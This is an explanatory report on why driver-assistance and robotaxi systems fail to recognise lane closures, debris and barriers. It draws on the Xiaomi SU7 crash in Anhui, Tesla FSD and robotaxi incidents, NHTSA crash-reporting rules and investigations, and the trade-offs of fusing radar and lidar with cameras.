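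Recognizing a row of cones as a lane closure also gives the car more time to respond. Suppose a crew closes a lane 3.6 m wide with a diagonal row of cones 20 m apart, starting at the lane's edge, with each cone 36 cm farther into the lane than the last. A car 1.9 m wide in the middle of the lane has 85 cm free on either side, so it would pass the first three cones and hit the fourth. A system that brakes only for objects in its path would not respond to the first three. One that recognizes the closure can respond to the first cone, 60 m earlier, which is about two seconds at 110 km/h.

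A car that fails to detect a closure will usually keep its speed. If it detects the cones but doesn't recognize that they mark a closure, it may slow down, hesitate or try to drive through a gap. Better sensors help mainly with detection. Recognizing the closure requires training on how people drive around closures, or software with an explicit rule that a row of cones closes the space behind it.

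With debris, the system has to judge whether the object could damage the car, rather than interpret a traffic arrangement. A flattened cardboard box and a steel plate can look very similar from 100 m.

### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, China, and all three people in the car died. Traffic had to cross to the opposite carriageway because of roadworks. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot (NOA), Xiaomi's driver assistance system for highways. Zhu's *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead* reproduces the company's published summary of the car's log.

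| Time | Event in Xiaomi's log |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | NOA comes on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | "Obstacle ahead" warning; NOA begins to slow the car |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, steers 22° left and presses the brake pedal to 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers 1° right, with the brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the concrete barrier |
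| 22:44:28 | Emergency call system activates |

Xiaomi estimated the impact speed at 97 km/h. The log records times in whole seconds and gives only a range for the impact, so the warning can only be placed roughly two to four seconds before it. A Chinese newspaper report, xdplus.cn's *三问小米SU7惨烈车祸* (2025) ("three questions about the Xiaomi SU7 crash"), puts the car about 64 m from the obstacle at the time of the warning. A car travels that far in two seconds at 116 km/h, so the figure may have been calculated rather than measured. KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* gives a range of 60–130 m.

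Under the earlier assumptions, a car braking hard from 116 km/h needs about 90 m to stop. If the warning came 130 m from the barrier, full emergency braking would have prevented the crash. If it came at 64 m, the car would still have hit the barrier, but at about 69 km/h, with half the energy of an impact at 97 km/h. The car actually slowed by only 19 km/h, to 97 km/h, in those two to four seconds, an average deceleration of 1.3–2.6 m/s².

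The driver took over about a second after the warning, faster than the 2.3-second average that TechNode (2025) cites from NHTSA. However, she braked below the level that KrASIA considers hard, about 60% on the same scale. TechNode also cites Chinese guidelines that call for at least ten seconds between a warning and the driver's takeover. To give that much notice at 116 km/h, the car would have to detect the barrier from 322 m away, which is beyond the 300 m range that Aumovio lists for its imaging radar. A system can realistically give ten seconds' notice of a closure only by reading the signs before it or getting the information from a map.

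Emergency braking didn't activate, which may be how Xiaomi designed it. According to Wenxuecity (2025), Xiaomi said the function works between 8 and 135 km/h but responds only to vehicles, pedestrians and two-wheelers. Xiaomi excluded cones, water-filled barriers, stones and animals. TechNode also lists barriers and guardrails as excluded, and links the exclusions to the risk of false braking. So although NOA had detected an obstacle and begun to slow down, the function that could have braked at full strength probably wasn't designed to react to it.

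The crashed Standard Edition had 11 cameras, 12 ultrasonic sensors and one radar but no lidar, KrASIA reports, so it was not a camera-only car. The radar probably received an echo from the concrete, but conventional systems discount echoes from stationary objects. An industry insider told KrASIA that the car's software used an occupancy network, and that such systems can detect objects up to about 100 m away on a highway but become much less reliable beyond 60 m. Those distances would explain a warning at 64 m.

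The same insider thought lidar would have helped, and the geometry supports this. If the barrier's visible face was 1 m wide and 80 cm tall, a lidar with points 0.1° apart would put about 30 points on it at 90 m. Lidar would help the car detect the concrete earlier, though the car still might not determine where traffic was supposed to go.

NOA may not have recognised the closure correctly before it detected the barrier. The diversion led to the opposite carriageway, which is on the left in China. The driver steered left, and the car's front passenger side hit the concrete. This suggests the car had continued towards the closed lane instead of following the diversion. Xiaomi's summary also lists no slowing for the roadworks before the obstacle warning. If NOA had recognised the diversion, it could have slowed well before the barrier came into range.

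Local authorities opened an investigation, but no official finding on the cause appears to be public. The timeline therefore depends on Xiaomi's own data. A commentator quoted by Wenxuecity objected that this made the company both player and referee.

In September 2025 Xiaomi recalled 116,887 Standard Edition cars for a software update. China's market regulator said that with NOA on, the cars had defects in how they recognised, warned of and handled certain extreme scenarios, according to Yicai Global's *Xiaomi Auto to Recall Third of Delivered SU7 Amid ADAS Safety Risks*. That description fits the Anhui crash, but the regulator's finding was about the model in general rather than that crash. China published draft safety rules for driver assistance two days before the recall, according to Caixin Global (2025).

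Xiaomi has since changed the hardware as well. Electrek reports that the next version of the SU7 has lidar and an imaging radar as standard, whereas the previous version had lidar only on the top trim. Older cars without lidar remain on the road, and in June 2026 Auto24's *Xiaomi SU7 перелетел через земляную насыпь из-за сбоя в системе безопасности* described one that drove over a large earth mound without its safety system reacting. The account comes from a single regional outlet, but Xiaomi's emergency braking does not cover obstacles of this kind.

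### A metal ramp in California

In September 2025, two Tesla enthusiasts set out from San Diego in a Model Y to cross the United States on FSD. About 60 miles in, the car was traveling at roughly 75 mph (121 km/h) when it hit a metal ramp lying on the highway and left the ground, as Dnistran (2025) describes in *Tesla Fan Attempts Coast-To-Coast FSD Drive*. FSD neither braked nor swerved, but nobody was hurt.

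Particle.news' *Tesla Influencers’ Coast-to-Coast FSD Attempt Ends 60 Miles In With Crash* says the object was visible in the onboard video for about eight seconds. No other account gives a figure, but Electrek's *Tesla influencers tried Elon Musk’s coast-to-coast self-driving, crashed before 60 miles* (2025) also reports that the passenger spotted it well ahead. A car at 75 mph travels 268 m in eight seconds. Under the earlier assumptions, it needs 97 m to stop with hard braking and 204 m with gentle braking, so it had room for either.

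Seeing an object is easier than identifying it. According to Futurism's *Bumpy Road*, the passenger first said that the ramp looked like roadkill, and it was clearly something solid only as the car got closer. If the ramp was 1 m wide and 15 cm high, it would be about 12 pixels wide and 2 pixels tall at AI4 resolution from 268 m, and 32 by 5 from 97 m. The cameras had about five seconds between those two points to capture a clearer image. The ramp would also have been hard to identify with a lidar whose points were 0.1° apart, which from 97 m would put about six points on it in most scans and none in some.

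FSD may have failed to detect the ramp, or it may have detected it and treated it as something the car could drive over. The car would have kept its speed either way, so the video doesn't show which happened. Only Tesla could find out, from any internal data the car saved.

Some evidence suggests this was more than bad luck. Jalopnik reported that when the car review site Edmunds tested a 2026 Model Y on the latest FSD software, the car would not avoid debris and the tester had to steer around it. Demaree said he had recently driven 1,000 miles (1,600 km) from Florida to Indiana on FSD without taking over, but one such trip is little evidence of how the car handles debris. If a dangerous object appears only once every 50,000 km, most trips of that length will not include one.

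The driver had time to prevent the crash too. Electrek notes that his hands were off the wheel until the last second. Electrek's Fred Lambert describes a harder case from 2020, when he drove over a blown-out truck tyre in a Model 3 on Autopilot. The truck he was following had hidden the tyre, leaving him less than two seconds to react. He braked, but Tesla still estimated the repairs at roughly $10,000. Model 3s of that age had radar, and Lambert did not know whether the car had detected the tyre.

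CleanTechnica (2025) reports a repair estimate of $22,275.82 for Demaree's car. The figure probably overstates the damage from the ramp. Most of it was for a new battery, which Tesla supplied under warranty because the old one already had a fault.

### Plastic posts in Austin

In August 2026 a passenger in Austin, Texas, filmed a Tesla robotaxi driving through a row of plastic posts. The posts marked off a kerb extension at a junction where the Model Y was turning right. According to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*, the car crept forward, backed up, crept forward again and then drove through the posts with a thud. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* gives a slightly different account, in which the car entered the blocked area, sat there for several seconds and could not reverse out.

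In both versions the car hesitated, which suggests that it had detected the posts. If so, the fault lay in how it responded to them. It may have misjudged the width of a gap or classified flexible posts as safe to push aside. Alternatively, it may have stopped because it couldn't find a path, then lost track of posts that were too close or too low for its cameras. A person may also have been driving remotely. iFeng's *特斯拉Robotaxi在美国撞穿路障后继续行驶* (2026) ("Tesla robotaxi drives on after breaking through a barrier in the US") notes that the video doesn't rule this out or show why the car went ahead.

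Street View images show that the posts had been there since at least February 2024, Carscoops reports, more than a year before Tesla began offering rides in Austin in June 2025. A detailed map could have included them. Tesla relies less on such maps than some of its competitors, so its cars have to work out a junction's layout mostly from camera images.

Tesla's robotaxis probably share much of their software with FSD, so the case is some evidence of how FSD handles closures. The robotaxi had nobody in the driver's seat. The outcome would probably have been different in a customer's car, because a supervising driver would have had several seconds to brake or steer while the car hesitated. A driver would have much less time to react if the car misjudged a closure on a motorway.

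The car could not have determined from lidar alone whether to drive between the posts. Waymo and Apollo Go robotaxis, which use lidar, have also had trouble with barriers.

A month before the video appeared, Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and had an "impeccable" safety record, with no notable incidents. One slow collision with plastic posts hardly disproves that claim. But the public knows about the collision only because a passenger was filming, so there may have been others that the public doesn't know about.

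### Robotaxi reports to the US government

Companies that run automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to NHTSA. Tesla at first kept its crash descriptions confidential, but the text of 17 reports, covering July 2025 to March 2026, became public in May 2026. All involved robotaxis with a safety monitor on board. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) attributes eight of the crashes to other road users and two to remote operators. In the remaining seven, the automated system hit a dog at 27 mph in one crash and fixed or parked objects at 18 mph or less in the other six.

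Only one report describes a collision with a work-zone barricade, and a remote operator was driving. In January 2026, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. The operator took control while the car was stopped, drove straight ahead and hit the barricade at about 9 mph. The coded fields in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) nevertheless list the automated system as engaged and the driver or operator type as "None", so anyone counting crashes from the codes alone would blame the software. The software had still failed in a milder way, since the monitor had to ask for help.

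Another remote operator had driven a robotaxi over a kerb and into a metal fence in July 2025. Electrek (2026) reports a third such crash, in Houston, and says that Tesla had filed 21 other reports before it first entered a remote driver in the relevant field of this one. Remote operators also see the road through the car's cameras, possibly with a delay, so these crashes don't show that a person in the car would have had the same difficulty.

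In some of the collisions that did involve the software, the car hit obstacles similar to those in this section. In September 2025 a robotaxi turned into a car park entrance at 6 mph and hit a metal chain. A car at that speed can stop in less than 2 m. If the chain was 1 cm thick, its thickness would span about 6 pixels from 5 m away at AI4 resolution, so image resolution alone is a poor explanation for the collision. In October a robotaxi's mirror hit a trailer hitch that stuck out into the street from a driveway. An occupancy network should capture a hitch like this, which a box around the trailer can leave out.

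In January 2026 a robotaxi came to a blocked alley and began to reverse, which suggests that it had recognised the blockage. It then backed into a wooden electricity pole at 1 mph. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* suggests that ultrasonic sensors and radar could have helped in such cases. This is most plausible for the pole. The car that hit the hitch was travelling at 18 mph and needed almost 9 m to stop, so a parking sensor would probably not have detected the hitch early enough.

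A later report shows that the categories can be misleading. NHTSA's data class a September 2026 robotaxi crash near a work zone in Dallas as a collision with a fixed object, but according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph. One of its two riders said they had sought medical care.

### Reports from supervised cars

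The public evidence about customers' cars is mostly anecdotal. In February 2025, Jonathan Challinger posted a picture of his Cybertruck after it had hit a light post. Fortune (2025) reports that he said FSD had failed to leave a lane that was ending, although no other vehicle was in the way, and that he had not been looking. A lane that ends permanently poses the same problem as a closed lane but is easier to map. Challinger is the only source for this account, and he had a reason to blame the software.

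VehicleFlaws' *NHTSA Complaint #11708476* reproduces a complaint from the owner of a 2026 Model Y in Massachusetts, who says FSD reversed out of a parking space into a low barrier. Former Tesla data labellers said they had repeatedly viewed more serious incidents, such as a Tesla hitting a concrete wall or failing to avoid a construction zone, according to a June letter from Senator Markey's office (2026). The labellers worked with footage the public never sees, so their accounts are useful evidence that such failures happen, but they can't establish how often, since Tesla would naturally select failures for labelling.

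The most thorough federal investigation of a work-zone crash concerns a Ford Mustang Mach-E that hit stationary vehicles on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March 2024. The car was using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system, and travelling about 27 mph over the work zone's speed limit. In 2026 the NTSB attributed the crash to a driver who was impaired by alcohol, distracted and overreliant on the system. The obstacles were ordinary vehicles, so the crash reveals little about how BlueCruise recognises barricades. It does show another danger of failing to respond to a work zone, because the car would have needed much less room to stop if the system had slowed it to the limit.

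### Which step failed

The table sorts the main cases by the step that most likely failed. Only the Xiaomi classification is based on a published log, and even in that case NOA may have detected the barrier some time before it warned the driver. The other classifications are inferred from how each car moved.

| Case | Sensors | Most likely failure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete barrier, Anhui | Cameras and one radar | Detected too late | Time of the warning in Xiaomi's log |
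| The diversion before that barrier | Cameras and one radar | Closure not understood | Inference from the car's path and speed |
| Metal ramp, California | Cameras | Not detected | Inference from the lack of braking; FSD may have judged the ramp harmless |
| Plastic posts, Austin | Cameras | Detected but misjudged | Inference from the hesitation; a remote operator is possible |
| Metal chain, Austin | Cameras | Not detected | Inference from Tesla's short description |
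| Trailer hitch, Austin | Cameras | Not detected, or clearance misjudged | Inference; the description fits both |
| Construction barricade, Austin | Cameras, with a remote human driver | Human error | Tesla's description |

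## Crash statistics and federal defect investigations

Most of the crashes described so far became known because someone died, filmed it or obtained the car's data. They show how driver assistance can fail, but not how often it does. Carmakers have reported thousands more crashes to NHTSA, and the agency has examined hundreds of them in detail.

### What carmakers have to report

NHTSA has required crash reports since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A carmaker must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and the crash involved a death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user. The report is due within five days of the carmaker learning about the crash.

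The 30-second window includes crashes in which the system switched off just before impact and some in which the driver had taken over and then made a mistake.

A company has to report a robotaxi crash if a vehicle needs a tow, but a tow alone doesn't require a report when the car was using driver assistance. A collision with debris can therefore wreck the underside of such a car without being reported. Nobody was hurt when the Model Y hit a metal ramp in California in 2025, so Tesla would have had to report that crash only if an airbag deployed.

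Carmakers can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the system's version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written description of the crash. *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla has redacted the description in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. The remaining fields can be misleading on their own, as in the Dallas robotaxi crash described earlier, where the object listed as a "fixed object" was a pothole.

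The Netherlands approved Tesla's FSD in April 2026, and its regulator sealed the safety review at Tesla's request, according to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026).

### Why the counts can't rank systems

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) puts Tesla's share of all Level 2 crash reports at about 85%, or nearly 4,000 crashes. It also reports a record monthly total of 236 in July 2026, including four fatal crashes. But carmakers don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, and Lambert believes Teslas cover more miles with driver assistance than any other make.

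The missing mileage data could reverse the ranking of Tesla and other makes. If Teslas drove 85% of all driver assistance miles, their reported crash rate would equal the average for other makes. At 50%, it would be 5.7 times as high, and at 95%, it would be less than a third as high.

Companies also differ in what share of their crashes they learn about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that some cars send data to the manufacturer almost immediately after a crash. Other manufacturers may learn of a crash only if the owner contacts them, and may never learn that driver assistance was on. If Tesla reported every reportable crash and its competitors reported a third of theirs, Tesla's 85% share of the reports would correspond to about 65% of the actual crashes.

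A fair comparison would also need mileage by type of road, because motorways generally have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. The data fields that NHTSA lists don't include which sensors the system was using, and the model year of an older Tesla isn't enough to identify them.

The reports are more useful for finding patterns worth investigating. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, driver assistance software from the company comma.ai, after five crashes into stopped vehicles. The crashes killed three people and injured 11 (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). Five similar crashes are a reason to look for a defect, even though they don't show whether openpilot crashes more often than other systems.

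### Tesla's own crash rates

Tesla knows how far its cars drive and publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), Tesla typically gives them as miles driven per crash in which an airbag, a seat-belt pretensioner or a pedestrian-protecting bonnet deployed.

This measure excludes most crashes. NHTSA found that only 18% of police-reported US crashes in 2021 involved an airbag deployment. Comparing a rate for airbag crashes with a rate for all police-reported crashes would therefore make a car look more than five times as safe as it is. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car can't send data if it has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

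Comparing Teslas with Autopilot on and off avoids part of this problem, since the same cars are in both groups. But drivers use Autopilot on a different mix of roads than when they drive manually. Suppose drivers have one airbag crash every 3 million miles on motorways and one every million miles elsewhere, whether Autopilot is on or off. If motorways account for 90% of Autopilot miles and 40% of manual miles, Tesla would report 2.5 million miles per crash with Autopilot and 1.4 million without. Autopilot would look almost twice as safe even though it hadn't prevented any crashes.

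The published rates also measure the system and its driver together. If Autopilot fails to detect a barricade but the driver brakes in time to avoid a crash, the failure does not appear in the crash rate. Supervision improves safety in such cases, but it also makes a low crash rate weak evidence that the system itself can handle barricades.

Tesla's marketing claims more than these figures show. In one post, the company said its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". At the earlier rate of one obstacle every 50,000 km, the fleet would pass about 16 obstacles in that time. These encounters provide valuable training examples, but the distance driven doesn't show that the software has learned to handle such obstacles.

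In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla to assess the accuracy of 15 public statements by the company or Elon Musk, including the post. In the letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the agency also asked for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by model and by whether the car was on FSD, on Autopilot or under manual control. The agency could use those figures to calculate crash rates that outsiders cannot.

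### The Wall Street Journal's reconstructions

In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reconstructed 222 of the more than 1,000 crashes that Tesla had reported to NHTSA, according to Jalopnik. The car veered suddenly in 44 of them (20%) and failed to stop or yield in 31 (14%).

The 31 crashes are the most relevant to unusual obstacles, but some could be collisions with ordinary cars. Reporters could find enough information about the 222 crashes but not the rest, so the 222 probably aren't typical. The 14% therefore can't be applied to all the crashes Tesla reported.

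The counts don't test the Journal's claim that Tesla's reliance on cameras endangers the public, because they don't separate cars using radar from cars using only cameras.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA can demand the video and data logs that Tesla withholds from the public. It opened its largest Autopilot investigation, EA22-002, after crashes into emergency vehicles and closed it in April 2024. According to its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), NHTSA reviewed 956 reported crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use.

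In 211 of the remaining 467 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In another 145 the car lost grip, often on a wet road, and in 111 the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident. Thirteen of the 467 crashes were fatal, killing 14 people, and all 13 were among the 211 frontal crashes.

NHTSA was able to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of the frontal crashes. The last column of the table shows how far a car travels in that time at 110 km/h, although actual speeds varied.

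| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share | Distance at 110 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 306 m or more |
| 5–10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 153–306 m |
| 2–5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 61–153 m |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Under 61 m |

A car travelling at 110 km/h needs 82 m to stop under hard braking, a distance it covers in 2.7 seconds at that speed. In the 59 crashes where the hazard was visible for at least five seconds, an attentive driver would have had time to notice it and stop.

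In the 135 crashes where NHTSA could determine the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. The agency concluded that Autopilot's checks on driver attention were too weak for a system that did so much of the driving. It also criticised Autopilot for switching off its automatic steering whenever the driver adjusted the steering by hand, which could discourage drivers from staying involved.

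The findings are limited evidence about unusual obstacles because NHTSA did not say how many of the 211 crashes involved overturned vehicles, barricades or debris. The emergency vehicles that prompted the investigation were upright, and one of the agency's examples is a child getting off a school bus. Autopilot clearly also failed with familiar objects, so the 211 crashes can't be attributed to gaps in its training on rare ones.

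The results don't measure the effect of removing radar either. NHTSA found the same pattern across all Tesla models and hardware versions, which suggests that the problem persisted with or without radar. But one version could still have crashed much more often per mile than another. The agency identifies the car in the fatal 2023 crash into a crossing truck in Virginia as a 2023 Model Y, which Tesla would have built without radar.

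The 211 crashes also exclude 75 involving the test version of FSD, which NHTSA counted separately. The conclusions therefore apply to Autopilot rather than FSD, which has since changed substantially.

### A recall aimed at drivers

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update intended to make warnings to drivers more effective. It had updated 98.8% of the cars by the end of 2025, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). The recall addressed misuse by drivers, so it would reduce crashes into unusual obstacles mainly by getting more drivers to watch the road.

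When NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked. ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla's recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot* reports that one concern was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. NHTSA also knew of at least 20 crashes involving updated cars, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). When the agency covered the driver-monitoring camera, it found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

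The camera test is stronger evidence than the 20 crashes, because the crash count would need to be compared with mileage before and after the recall. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, Philip Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who commented on the Fontana crash, accused Tesla of doing "the least possible remedy." No outcome of the inquiry appears to be public.

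### FSD in glare, fog and dust

A separate NHTSA investigation, opened in October 2024 after four FSD crashes in poor visibility, deals directly with the limits of cameras. By March 2026 the agency had identified nine such crashes and upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall, according to Transport Topics' *NHTSA Escalates Safety Probe of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving'* (2026). The investigation now covers about 3.2 million cars, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe*.

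One of the nine crashes was fatal. It happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024, according to NHTSA. The reporting deadline runs from when a company learns of a crash, so the seven-month gap alone doesn't prove the report was late.

The alleged defect is in software that is supposed to detect when poor visibility impairs the cameras and warn the driver in time to take over. Tesla introduced this software in 2021, when it began switching to cameras alone. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect the poor visibility or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact.

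Tesla began developing an improved version the day after it reported the fatal crash. It concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning would count as an effect even if the driver still crashed, so the update would probably have prevented at most three. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

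The nine don't include the additional crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, in which FSD lost or never detected a vehicle ahead. The total could be higher, because Tesla said limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently.

Tesla has also tried to improve the image itself. In April 2025 it told investors that "direct photon counting" had eliminated the loss of camera performance in glare. The term presumably means that the network uses the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of an image processed for human viewing. Raw readings could preserve faint contrast, but they can't recover detail that glare has already erased. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the test results and its assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash.

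The agency is also investigating Tesla's 2024 decision to change the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and remove its chime. The change could make drivers less likely to notice the alert when it matters, though it could make sense if the alert appeared too often and drivers had started to ignore it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any studies it did of the effect on safety.

### "Radar Saves Us"

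During the first stage of the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA calls the document "particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras in the nine crashes. The agency asks for related emails, meeting notes, test records and safety assessments.

The document's contents are not public. Electrek argues that it "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence that radar catches hazards cameras miss, but this is a guess based on the title. Such evidence could show that Tesla knew about a safety problem when it switched to cameras. The document could instead describe a single incident or one engineer's case for keeping radar.

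Musk's reasons for removing radar are better documented. In messages to Fred Lambert of Electrek, he conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. He argued that ordinary radar added more noise than useful information. Several imaging radars are now on sale, which weakens his claim that none exist. His claim about noise is plausible for stationary objects but less convincing for moving cars, which conventional radar can detect even in fog.

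Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer the letter. It could request an extension and ask NHTSA to keep its answers confidential. By early December 2026, neither a reply from Tesla nor a decision by the agency appeared to be public.

### Where poor visibility and unusual obstacles overlap

The visibility investigation is about glare, fog and dust. The vehicles that FSD lost track of or never detected may have been ordinary. A recall could fix the warnings without improving how the car responds to an overturned truck in clear weather.

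The two problems overlap when an unusual obstacle is also hard to see. A white trailer roof under a low sun has little contrast, and its shape is unfamiliar to the software. The system may be able to track a normal car until glare hides most of its outline but lose an overturned truck sooner, because the parts still visible don't resemble what it was trained on.

In both cases, the system also needs to detect when its output is unreliable. Poor visibility is probably easier to detect, because glare or fog affects much of the image and can last for several seconds. An overturned truck may occupy a small part of an otherwise clear image, so software that checks only image quality would not warn the driver.

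If the undetected vehicles were moving, adding conventional radar might fix the failures NHTSA is investigating but still leave the car unable to stop for an overturned truck.

### False braking after Tesla removed radar

Tesla drivers began reporting more false braking in late 2021, several months after the company started removing radar. NHTSA had received 99 complaints by the end of that year and 314 by 16 February 2022, when it opened an investigation covering 695,000 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars.

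The closing summary, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), counts reports on roughly 25,900 cars, or 3.7% of the total. The cars typically slowed by 10–20 mph (16–32 km/h) within one to three seconds while traveling at highway speed with no vehicle ahead in the lane. Many drivers described sunny conditions and shadows on the road.

Shadows are a likely cause of the false braking, because a camera may mistake one for an object while a radar gets no echo from it. In a car that required both sensors to agree, the radar would have prevented this kind of error. NHTSA found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the change from radar and cameras to cameras alone. But complaints also rose around the time of a recall and news coverage, so some drivers may have reported an existing problem because they had just read about it. The investigation had no comparison group of older cars that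 still used radar.

Tesla released two software updates in February and March 2022 that addressed the problem. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The decline suggests that a camera-only system can avoid most false braking of this kind, although drivers may also have become used to it and stopped complaining.

It is unclear whether Tesla made the cars better at recognising shadows or just less likely to brake in general, which would have made them miss more obstacles. For FSD updates since April 2023, NHTSA has asked Tesla how it reduced false braking in poor visibility and whether the changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. The answers would be some of the best evidence on the trade-off between false braking and missed hazards in cars on sale.

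NHTSA closed the false-braking investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. It had identified no collisions and judged the danger to drivers low. When a car slows by 15 mph over two seconds, a following car that keeps its speed gets about 7 m closer, so a driver at a safe distance normally has time to respond. The agency added that closing the investigation did not rule out a defect.

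### Two Teslas that stopped in live lanes

A car that stops completely on a motorway is in much greater danger. At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a 2020 Tesla Model 3 was stopped in the middle eastbound lane of Interstate 4 in Florida when a truck hit it from behind and pushed it into another truck. The Tesla's driver died. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* that the Florida Highway Patrol could not explain why the car had stopped.

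Just after 3 a.m. on 31 October 2025, a pickup hit another stationary 2020 Model 3 on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, and killed the Tesla's driver. Lambert (2026), in *A second Tesla driver died stopped on a freeway with Autopilot/Self-Driving on*, matched this crash to a report that Tesla had filed with NHTSA, as he had done for the crash in Florida. Both reports list the car's speed as 0 mph and driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla redacted the descriptions, so neither report shows why the car stopped.

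False braking is one possible explanation. Another is that the driver had stopped responding to warnings, since some driver assistance systems are designed to stop the car when that happens. NHTSA counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, so the driver may instead have stopped the car. Both cars came from model years in which Tesla still fitted radar, but they may have been using only cameras by 2025.

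The crashes also differ from the complaints about false braking. NHTSA found that the cars in those complaints did not come to a complete stop, and that drivers typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking. If false braking caused the two fatal stops, something must also have kept the cars from speeding up again. Tesla says in its reports that it holds data from both cars, which could show whether false braking caused the stops.

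## How cars with radar or lidar fare with the same obstacles

Radar or lidar can help a car stop for an overturned truck only if the software acts on the sensor's data when the camera misses the truck. Cars with these sensors have a mixed record on public roads. Ford's driver assistance cars, which have radar, have hit stationary vehicles at motorway speed. Waymo's robotaxis, which have both radar and lidar, have driven into closed freeway lanes.

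### Combining the data

Some software combines the raw measurements before it looks for objects. For example, it can project each lidar point onto the camera image, so that some pixels have a measured distance as well as a colour. A faint edge in the image and two lidar points in the same place may then be enough to detect an object, though neither would be enough alone. The method requires precise alignment. If the lidar measures a point 50 milliseconds before the camera records it, a car at 110 km/h moves 1.5 m in between.

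Other systems combine learned features. A separate network, called an encoder, extracts these features from each type of sensor's data, and a shared network merges them into one representation of the surroundings. Waymo does this, according to a talk its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gave to start-up founders, covered in Electrek's *Waymo CEO explains why Tesla’s camera-only self-driving falls short* (2026). The shared network learns from examples how much weight to give each sensor. If the camera was enough for nearly every object in training, the network may learn to give the lidar too little weight, and the lidar then helps less with a rare obstacle. Developers can counteract this by blanking out one sensor at random during training.

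Software can also match objects by position after each sensor has produced its own list of detections. Engineers can then easily check which sensor failed, but this method discards weak evidence. Suppose the camera and the lidar each give an obstacle a score of 40%, and the threshold is 50%. Neither sensor reports it, even though two different sensors seldom raise a false alarm at the same spot. The software may also match a radar echo to the wrong object, because conventional radar blurs echoes over several metres at long range.

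### When the sensors disagree

Suppose a camera misses 1 obstacle in 100 and a lidar also misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent and the car brakes when either detects an obstacle, it will miss 1 in 10,000. If it brakes only when both detect it, it will miss about 1 in 50, twice as many as with one sensor.

The agreement rule also has the benefit of reducing false braking. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 50,000 harmless lookalikes for each real obstacle and a sensor that mistakes 0.1% of them for obstacles.

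| The car brakes when | Obstacles missed | False brakings per real obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Its only sensor detects something | 1 in 100 | 50 |
| Either of two sensors detects something | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Both sensors detect something | About 1 in 50 | 0.05 |

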